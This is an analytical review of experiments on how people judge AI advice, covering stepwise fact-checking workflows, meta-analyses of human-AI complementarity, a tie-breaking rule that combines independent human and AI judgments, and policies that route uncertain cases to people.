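All four groups had the same documents, but the stepwise design sorted them by check, showed people the list of checks before their first decision, and required an answer to each check. The experiment can't separate the effects of these three changes.

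Each participant judged ten claims, and the AI was right on seven. The researchers used only claims that the AI had split into checks correctly. Each of its three wrong verdicts came from wrong answers to one or two of those checks.

### More mistakes when the AI was right

The rows for right and wrong verdicts are averages of the accuracy that the paper reports for each claim:

| | Verdict only | Plan shown | Stepwise | Stepwise with ratings |
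|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 71% | 67% | 66% | 62% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 86% | 86% | 80% | 74% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 34% | 24% | 34% | 32% |
| Final agreement with the AI | 80% | 83% | 75% | 72% |
| Switch rate | 47% | 54% | 46% | 52% |
| Relative AI reliance | 60% | 54% | 48% | 52% |
| Relative self-reliance | 73% | 47% | 65% | 46% |

The differences in overall accuracy, agreement and relative self-reliance were statistically significant, but those in switch rate and relative AI reliance were not. The best group was only as accurate as the AI alone, which was right on 70% of the claims.

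The stepwise workflow helped when the AI's advice was misleading, as He and colleagues conclude, but only in comparison with showing the plan. On misleading advice, stepwise participants were 10 percentage points more accurate than people who saw the plan, but no more accurate than people who saw only the verdict. Showing the plan seems to have made people less accurate on these claims, and working through the steps seems to have reversed that. When the AI was right, stepwise participants were 6 points less accurate than the plan group. At these rates, the stepwise design is better than showing the plan only if the AI is right less than about 62% of the time.

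The paper also reports that showing the plan significantly increased agreement with the AI, from 80% to 83%, but this difference is missing from its list of significant differences between pairs of groups. The fall in relative self-reliance from 73% to 47% is better evidence that the plan made people easier to mislead, although each person saw only three wrong verdicts.

The researchers excluded anyone who finished in under 15 minutes. The verdict-only group had the least work to do, so this rule may have left it with unusually careful people and made its results look better than they otherwise would have.

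### Doubting one part of a claim

Stepwise participants agreed with the AI less often than the verdict-only group did. But when their first decision differed from the AI's, both groups switched to its verdict about equally often (46% and 47%). The stepwise group's lower agreement was therefore probably mostly due to first decisions that differed from the AI's more often, rather than to being more reluctant to follow it.

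Sorting the claims by whether they were true suggests what changed:

| Accuracy | Number of claims | Verdict only | Stepwise | Stepwise with ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True claim, AI said true | 4 | 86% | 75% | 76% |
| True claim, AI said false | 1 | 33% | 15% | 28% |
| False claim, AI said false | 3 | 88% | 86% | 73% |
| False claim, AI said true | 2 | 34% | 44% | 34% |

The stepwise group did worse than the verdict-only group on true claims, whether the AI was right or wrong. They did better only on the two false claims that the AI had called true. This pattern suggests that they were more inclined to answer "false", rather than better at catching the AI's mistakes. A compound claim is true only if every part is true, so someone who judges each of three parts separately has three chances to reject it.

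Missing evidence may have added to this. One true claim concerned Adrian Haynes, a Wampanoag chief who served in the US Navy, and the documents didn't settle one of its three parts. The AI correctly called the claim true. In the verdict-only group, 80% of people got it right, compared with 63% of those who saw the plan and 50% of stepwise participants. The documents also lacked evidence for part of a claim about the journalist Stephanie Flanders, but that claim was false, and 84% of stepwise participants got it right. Anyone who treated an unsupported part as false would be right about Flanders but wrong about Haynes. With only ten claims, though, the particular topics could easily explain some of the pattern.

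He and colleagues suggest instead that the steps made people more critical. Part of their evidence is that participants who followed the steps became less confident after seeing the AI's advice. But the researchers measured these participants' initial confidence by averaging their confidence in the three checks, and people should be less sure of a whole claim than of its parts. Someone who is 90% sure of each of three unrelated facts should be only 73% sure that all three are true (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). Confidence could therefore fall between the two measurements even if the AI's advice had no effect on it.

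### The cost of rating documents

People who rated the documents answered the individual checks less accurately than the plain stepwise group, although the ratings were meant to improve those answers. Their overall accuracy was also lower, at 62% compared with 66%. They reported significantly more mental effort than any other group, and more frustration than the verdict-only group. The paper reports no such increase for the stepwise workflow without ratings. Stated trust in the AI did not differ significantly among the designs.

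He and colleagues think that the extra effort outweighed the benefits of working in steps, and that uncertain participants may then have relied more on the AI. The second part of this explanation doesn't fit the results well. The rating group agreed with the AI less often than any other group, and its accuracy fell by 13 points on the false claims that the AI had correctly rejected. Relying more on the AI would have raised accuracy on those claims.

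People who rated documents did slightly better than the plain stepwise group on true claims but much worse on false ones. This may be partly because the rating scale offered two grades of support and only one of contradiction, which could have encouraged people to look for support. That explanation is a guess, and tiredness or distraction could also have lowered accuracy.

The drawback may depend on what people are asked to reflect on. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, some people judging AI output were prompted to think about the AI's plan. Accuracy was highest with prompts about the plan's assumptions, and "what if" prompts gave lower accuracy than no prompt. Most of the differences between pairs of groups were not statistically significant.

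### Did good step judgments cause good final answers?

Participants in the two stepwise groups answered 73% of the individual checks correctly. He and colleagues split these people into halves by this score and compared their final answers:

| | Better half on the checks | Worse half on the checks |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 70% | 58% |
| Agreement with the AI | 78% | 70% |
| Relative AI reliance | 59% | 41% |
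| Relative self-reliance | 56% | 55% |

The researchers take this as support for their prediction that judging the steps more accurately leads people to rely more appropriately on the final verdict. Some causal link is almost certain, because the answer to the whole claim follows from the answers to its parts. Someone who wrongly rejects one part of a true claim will also reject the claim, unless the AI's verdict changes their mind.

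But people were not assigned to judge the steps well or badly, and those who read carefully or were better at the task would probably have done well on both the steps and the final answers in any design. The split also pools the two stepwise groups. People who rated documents did worse on the checks, so more of them must have ended up in the worse half, and any other effect of the ratings on their final answers is mixed into the comparison.

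A comparison with the verdict-only group suggests that carefulness or ability explains much of the difference. The better half's accuracy and agreement imply that they were right about 84% of the time when the AI was right and 37% of the time when it was wrong, compared with 86% and 34% for the whole verdict-only group. So the people who handled the steps best did about as well as a group that never worked through them. If the stepwise workflow helped careful people, they should have done better than a group that also included careless people.

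The two halves also had almost the same relative self-reliance, so people who judged the steps well were no better at keeping a correct first answer when the AI contradicted it. They did better mainly because they accepted more of the AI's correct advice. This is useful, but the usual reason for showing people the steps is to protect them from misleading advice.

The document ratings made people's judgments on the steps worse, so the experiment can't show how better judgments would have affected their final answers. A better test would give a randomly chosen group help with the individual steps, such as highlighting the relevant sentence in each document, and measure whether their final answers improved.

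### Longer chains of steps

These results are a reason not to assume that showing an AI's steps will help people catch its mistakes. They don't show how people would handle a long chain of steps, because every claim had exactly three checks, the checks were largely independent, and the plan was always correct. In a longer task, one early mistake can make every later step wrong, or the AI can leave out a necessary step.

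Real records of an AI's work are also much messier. According to *HANSEL* (2026), the full log of an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks such as browsing the web, can include failed actions and abandoned searches that contribute nothing to the answer. People may not read the whole log, whereas the stepwise participants had to answer every check. In interviews cited by *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026), 17 software developers said they checked agents' work by sampling parts of it.

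*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied longer records from a web-browsing agent. Twelve employees of a technology company judged the agent's answers using three kinds of summary. They correctly judged 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's process, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the process looked reasonable. The fact-checking plan may have misled people for the same reason. Each kind of summary came with different tasks, so the tasks may account for some of the gap. In a later test with 12 people, a new interface based on requirements and assumptions helped people find mistakes faster but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy. When people missed a mistake, they were more confident that the agent was right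 if they had used the new interface.

Showing steps can work better when each one is easy to check. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 125 people to one of four displays of an AI's solutions to school mathematics problems, each with four to seven steps. People detected 73.5% of errors with ordinary text. With interactive displays, which colour-coded the quantities and let people move through the solution at their own pace, they detected 80.6% to 85.6% and were slightly faster. Random assignment makes this stronger evidence that the presentation of steps matters than the comparison between good and poor step judges. But the screen showed everything needed to check the arithmetic, whereas the fact about Adrian Haynes was missing. Nine in ten solutions in the researchers' pool also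 contained a mistake, so the experiment is a poor guide to how often such displays would lead people to reject correct work.

More structure can cause such false alarms. In Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, 50 people examined reasoning by OpenAI's GPT-5 in six formats. They wrongly reported a mistake in 8% of correct solutions written as plain step-by-step text, but in 19% of those that began with a plan and 21% of those divided into smaller problems. The percentages suggest only about 25 judgments per format, with roughly two false alarms for plain text and five for each of the other two, so the difference could easily be due to chance, though it resembles how readily the stepwise participants rejected true claims. Despite the false alarms, people most often chose the format that began with a plan as their favourite.

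## Combining separate human and AI judgments by rule

Most of the designs so far ask a person to weigh the AI's output against their own view. A designer can instead have the person answer without seeing the AI's output, then use a fixed rule to combine the two answers into a decision. On ten existing datasets, one such rule was more accurate than giving people the AI's advice. But it took more human time, and on average it seems to have done no better than the AI alone.

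### Combinations that fall short of their better half

The main reason to look beyond advice is that it seldom leads to complementarity, in which a person and an AI together outperform either alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with an AI scored 0.64 standard deviations higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The second comparison slightly overstates the shortfall, because picking the higher of two measured scores tends to pick one raised by chance.

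The combination beat people alone by 0.46 when people were better than the AI at the task, but fell 0.54 short of the AI alone when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust an AI. They cite an experiment in which the AI was 73% accurate both at identifying birds and at spotting fake hotel reviews. People identified birds correctly 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. On the reviews, they were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was still below the AI's own accuracy.

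In more than 95% of the systems, people made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. This does little harm to accuracy when people are better than the AI, since they can keep their own answers, but when the AI is better, they lower accuracy each time they reject a correct answer from it.

On average, neither explanations nor confidence displays made a significant difference. But an average over so many tasks can hide opposite effects, such as the benefit of a drawn path in a hard maze and the harm of a persuasive argument for a wrong exam answer.

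Newer AI models have not removed the shortfall. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find, read and summarise experiments involving generative AI, and had collected 1,955 results from 420 papers by late October 2026. People with AI scored 0.53 higher than people alone. Only 171 results also allowed a comparison with AI alone, and in those, people with AI scored 0.35 lower than the better of people alone and AI alone (0.20 lower without outlying experiments).

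This time, explanations and dividing the work into separate parts for the person and the AI were each associated with larger gains over unaided people. Dividing the work was also associated with better results compared with whichever of the two did better alone. The researchers treat these findings as exploratory, because experiments that included explanations may have differed in other ways. The agents may also have made mistakes, and people checked only 30 papers at each stage.

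### Calling in a second person

*The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule for yes-or-no decisions. A person and an AI each judge the case without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person decides, also without seeing the AI's answer.

In an invented example, each person is right 75% of the time, the AI is right 80% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. The first person and the AI are both right on 60% of cases (0.75 × 0.80) and both wrong on 5%. They disagree on the other 35%, and the second person settles three-quarters of those correctly:

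accuracy = 0.60 + 0.35 × 0.75 = 86%

This beats the person by 11 points and the AI by 6, and uses an average of 1.35 people per case. A majority vote of three people would be right 84% of the time and use about 2.4 people per case, because the third is needed only when the first two disagree.

Even if people never see the AI's output, its mistakes can still affect the decision. When the AI is right, the rule fails only if both people are wrong, so it succeeds 94% of the time in this example. When the AI is wrong, the rule succeeds only if both people are right, which happens 56% of the time, compared with 75% for one person working alone. Like the invented design A, the rule does very well when the AI is right and badly when it is wrong.

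### Ten datasets and no new participants

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared this rule with ordinary advice by reanalysing 41,809 human judgments from earlier experiments. Of the ten datasets, two covered skin cancer and two covered growths seen in colonoscopies, one with expert physicians and one with less experienced ones. The other six covered beer reviews, book reviews, hotel reviews, deepfake videos, news headlines, and predictions of whether offenders would be arrested again. The beer and book reviews came from Bansal and colleagues' experiment.

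For each case, the researchers applied the rule to the AI's recorded answer and the answers of every possible pair of people who had judged the case unaided. They then compared the rule's accuracy with that of people who had received the AI's advice, some in a one-step workflow and others after giving their own answer first.

The rule was more accurate than advice in all ten datasets, by 0.3 points (beer reviews) to 6.6 points (hotel reviews). In four of the ten, the 95% interval for the gain included zero. The pooled gain was 4.45 points, but more than half of the cases were rearrest predictions, where the gain was 5.8 points. The average gain is 3.4 points if each dataset counts equally.

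The rule used between 1.20 and 1.49 people per case, while advice used one. Berger and colleagues did not test what advice could achieve with the same amount of human work. For instance, an organisation could ask a second advised person whenever the first rejects the AI's verdict.

They also compared the rule with 16 displays that gave people more than the AI's verdict, mostly explanations. The rule did better in 11 comparisons, about equally well in two and worse in three. But three of those 11 displays left out the AI's verdict, so people had less information than the rule did. The rule did worse only on hotel reviews, where unaided people were right just 51% of the time, so a second person's judgment was little better than chance. When people saw the verdict along with a statement of how accurate the AI was, their accuracy was 6 points higher than the rule's. If an AI is far better than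 the people it advises, telling them so may help more than calling in a second person.

The rule's accuracy also depends on who the second person is. In the five datasets that allowed the comparison, the rule was 1 to 3 points less accurate than advice when the second person was below average, and 6 to 17 points more accurate when the second person was a top performer. Berger and colleagues therefore suggest keeping scarce experts for the disputed cases. A hospital could do this by having junior doctors read every scan and senior doctors settle disagreements.

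### Why disputed cases are harder

Across the datasets, the first person and the AI disagreed on about a third of cases. In those cases, the second person gave the right answer 71% of the time when the AI was right, but only 47% of the time when it was wrong. If errors were unrelated, the two figures would be about equal. The gap suggests that cases that mislead an AI, such as a harmless mole that looks like a melanoma, often mislead people too.

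People who received advice behaved very differently. When they disagreed with the AI, they accepted its answer 34% of the time if it was right, and kept their own correct answer 80% of the time if it was wrong. They were therefore much better than the rule at resisting bad advice, but the rule made up for this by accepting far more good advice. (For four of the ten datasets, the researchers had to infer these rates by comparing different groups of people.)

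These rates bring the invented example closer to reality:

| | Both right | Disputed | Disputes settled correctly | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule, unrelated errors | 60% | 35% | 75% | 86% |
| Rule, harder disputes | 60% | 35% | 61% | 81% |
| Rule, harder disputes and more shared errors | 65% | 25% | 61% | 80% |
| Advice, at the rates above | 60% | 35% | 54% | 79% |
| AI alone | | | | 80% |

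The third row assumes that the first person and the AI are both wrong on 10% of cases instead of 5%, although each is as accurate as before. Nobody reviews a case when the two agree, so their shared errors go uncorrected. The additional shared errors lower the rule's accuracy from 86% to 84%, even if the second person still settles 75% of disputes correctly. If the disputes are also harder to settle, the rule is only as accurate as the AI alone.

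Something similar seems to have happened in the real data. The AI was right in about 62% of disputes, and the second person also settled about 62% of them correctly. Accepting the AI's answer in every dispute would therefore have been as accurate, on average, as asking a second person. The results varied widely, though. The rule did worse than the AI on hotel reviews, where people were little better than chance, and would have done better than the AI where people were more skilled. In their earlier paper, Berger and colleagues applied the rule to six datasets on skin cancer, deepfakes, forecasting and rearrest. It was 2 to 10 points more accurate than a three-person majority vote and needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgments, but it was less accurate than the AI alone on all six datasets.

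The reanalysis may understate how well a second person can do, because none of these people knew they were settling a dispute. A physician who knows that a colleague and an AI have disagreed might look more carefully, but might also be less confident and guess more. Only an experiment with real disputes could show which happens.

Unlike a majority vote of three people, the rule also lets an organisation choose which mistakes it would rather make, because it can adjust how readily the AI flags a case. If a clinic sets its AI to flag a scan at the slightest sign of cancer, the AI will rarely clear anyone, and a patient will usually go home only if two people independently find nothing wrong. The clinic would miss fewer cancers but call back more healthy patients.

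### Asking people only about uncertain cases

Under the tie-breaking rule, at least one person judges every case, even when the AI is almost certainly right. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) tested whether people should see those cases at all and, if so, whether they should also see the AI's prediction. Agarwal and Moehring had also worked on the experiment in which radiologists read chest X-rays with and without AI.

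Online participants estimated the probability that statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. They could search the web, and they earned 35 cents for each correct answer plus a chance of winning $20 that grew with their accuracy. The AI was GPT-4o without web access. The researchers adjusted its probabilities so that about 70% of the statements it rated 70% likely to be true were true.

In the first stage, 1,501 people saw the AI's probability for every statement. When it was 50%, and so no help, people were right 62% of the time. When it was below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better by simply following it. The researchers used these results to design several policies, and in the second stage each participant judged eight statements under each of five:

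| Who decides | People see the AI's prediction | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People decide everything | no | 68.9% |
| People decide everything | yes | 72.3% |
| People decide everything | only as one of three levels | 72.5% |
| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest | no | 74.7% |
| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest | yes | 74.9% |

The AI alone was right on 73.3% of cases. Showing its prediction raised accuracy by 3.5 points (before rounding) when people decided every case. When the AI decided the cases it was confident about, showing people its prediction on the rest raised accuracy by only 0.2 points, a gain that could easily be due to chance. This makes sense, because the remaining predictions were close to 50% and gave people little information. As in the Gemini fact-checking system, most of the benefit came from choosing whether a person or the AI should judge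 each case.

A more elaborate rule hardly improved on this. The researchers calculated that a statistical formula combining the AI's probability with a person's own estimate could reach at most 75.3% accuracy, only 0.4 points higher. It would also need a person to judge every statement instead of fewer than half. But people had already seen the AI's prediction when they gave their estimates, so the calculation doesn't show how much separate judgments could add.

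Nobody has tried the tie-breaking rule on these statements. At the dispute rates from the ten datasets, an AI that is right 73.3% of the time and people who are right 68.9% of the time would together be right about 75% of the time under the rule. Accuracy was roughly the same when the AI decided the confident cases, but the tie-breaking rule would take about three times as many human judgments.

### Effort, overconfidence and better AI

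Hiding the AI's prediction should also stop people from relying on it and putting in less effort, but that was a weak reason to hide it in the task Agarwal and colleagues studied. People spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI rated it as certainly true than when its rating favored neither true nor false. Overall, seeing the predictions lowered three measures of effort by 9% to 11%. The researchers estimate that this drop in effort did little harm to the quality of people's own judgments, except on statements that the AI rated false with high confidence.

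People's overconfidence was the larger problem. When they reported that a statement was certainly false, it was true 29% of the time. In a model of how people combined their own judgment with the AI's, removing their overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting the weight they gave the AI would have added only 0.1. The researchers had not planned this analysis. The earlier chest X-ray experiment also found the opposite among radiologists, who judged their own skill fairly well but gave the AI too little weight. If both results are right, a designer who wants people to use advice better needs to know which mistake they make, whereas a fixed rule can work without that knowledge.

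GPT-4o was a leading model when the experiment ran in 2024. Agarwal and colleagues also estimated what would happen with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, if people responded to its probabilities in the same way:

| | GPT-4o, as in the experiment | GPT-5.6 Sol with web search |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides everything | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| People decide everything, with the AI's prediction | 74.1% | 83.0% |
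| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest with its prediction | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of statements that people decide | 46% | 14% |

(The GPT-4o figures differ slightly from the experiment's because they come from a sample of 5,000 statements.)

With the better AI, giving people its advice and letting them make the final decision would lower accuracy by more than 3 points compared with letting the AI decide alone. Having people judge only the statements the AI is uncertain about would raise accuracy by 0.3 points. Even that gain may be overstated, because 12 of the 20 apparent AI mistakes the researchers checked came from wrong or ambiguous labels in the database.

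### What people can do with advice

A rule that combines two answers can only choose between them. That is enough for a yes-or-no question, but a physician making a diagnosis may need a possibility they hadn't considered, or may combine part of the AI's analysis with part of their own. Berger and colleagues expect the tie-breaking rule to work for open-ended problems too, but all their datasets offered a choice between two answers. The physicians in Everett and colleagues' study improved their answers by revising whole lists of diagnoses and next steps, which a vote couldn't have done.

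People can also learn from advice, as Green and Chen's participants did when they saw a model's risk estimates. But Berger and colleagues warn that people who always have an AI's answer could lose the skill to work without one, and argue that separate judgments protect against this. A hospital could try to get both benefits by showing doctors the AI's answer after the decision is final. However, doctors who learn from the same AI for years may come to make its mistakes, and its agreement with them would then be weaker evidence that they are right.

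An interview about the fact-checking research, published by the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, describes how training AI systems to focus on information that people aren't already using could reduce that overlap. Such an AI might look worse when tested alone but be more useful both as an advisor and as one of two separate judges.

The strongest argument for showing people the AI's advice may be that someone has to be accountable for the decision. Under the tie-breaking rule, at least one person has always given the answer that becomes final, and Berger and colleagues argue that this preserves human responsibility. The rule does this better than letting the AI decide cases where its confidence is high, because no person looks at those cases. But a patient may also want to know why two doctors disagreed and what the AI found. A second doctor who never saw the AI's output can't explain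 why the AI reached a different answer, and the first doctor may not learn that someone overruled them.

Breast-screening services already have a partial solution. In ScreenTrustCAD, the radiologists and the AI first judged each case separately, and a consensus conference, where people could discuss the evidence, made the final decision. The last step is then no longer independent, so a persuasive but wrong AI finding could sway the whole conference. A conference also takes more time than a single tie-breaker, so it is more practical when only a few cases in a hundred reach that stage than when a third do.
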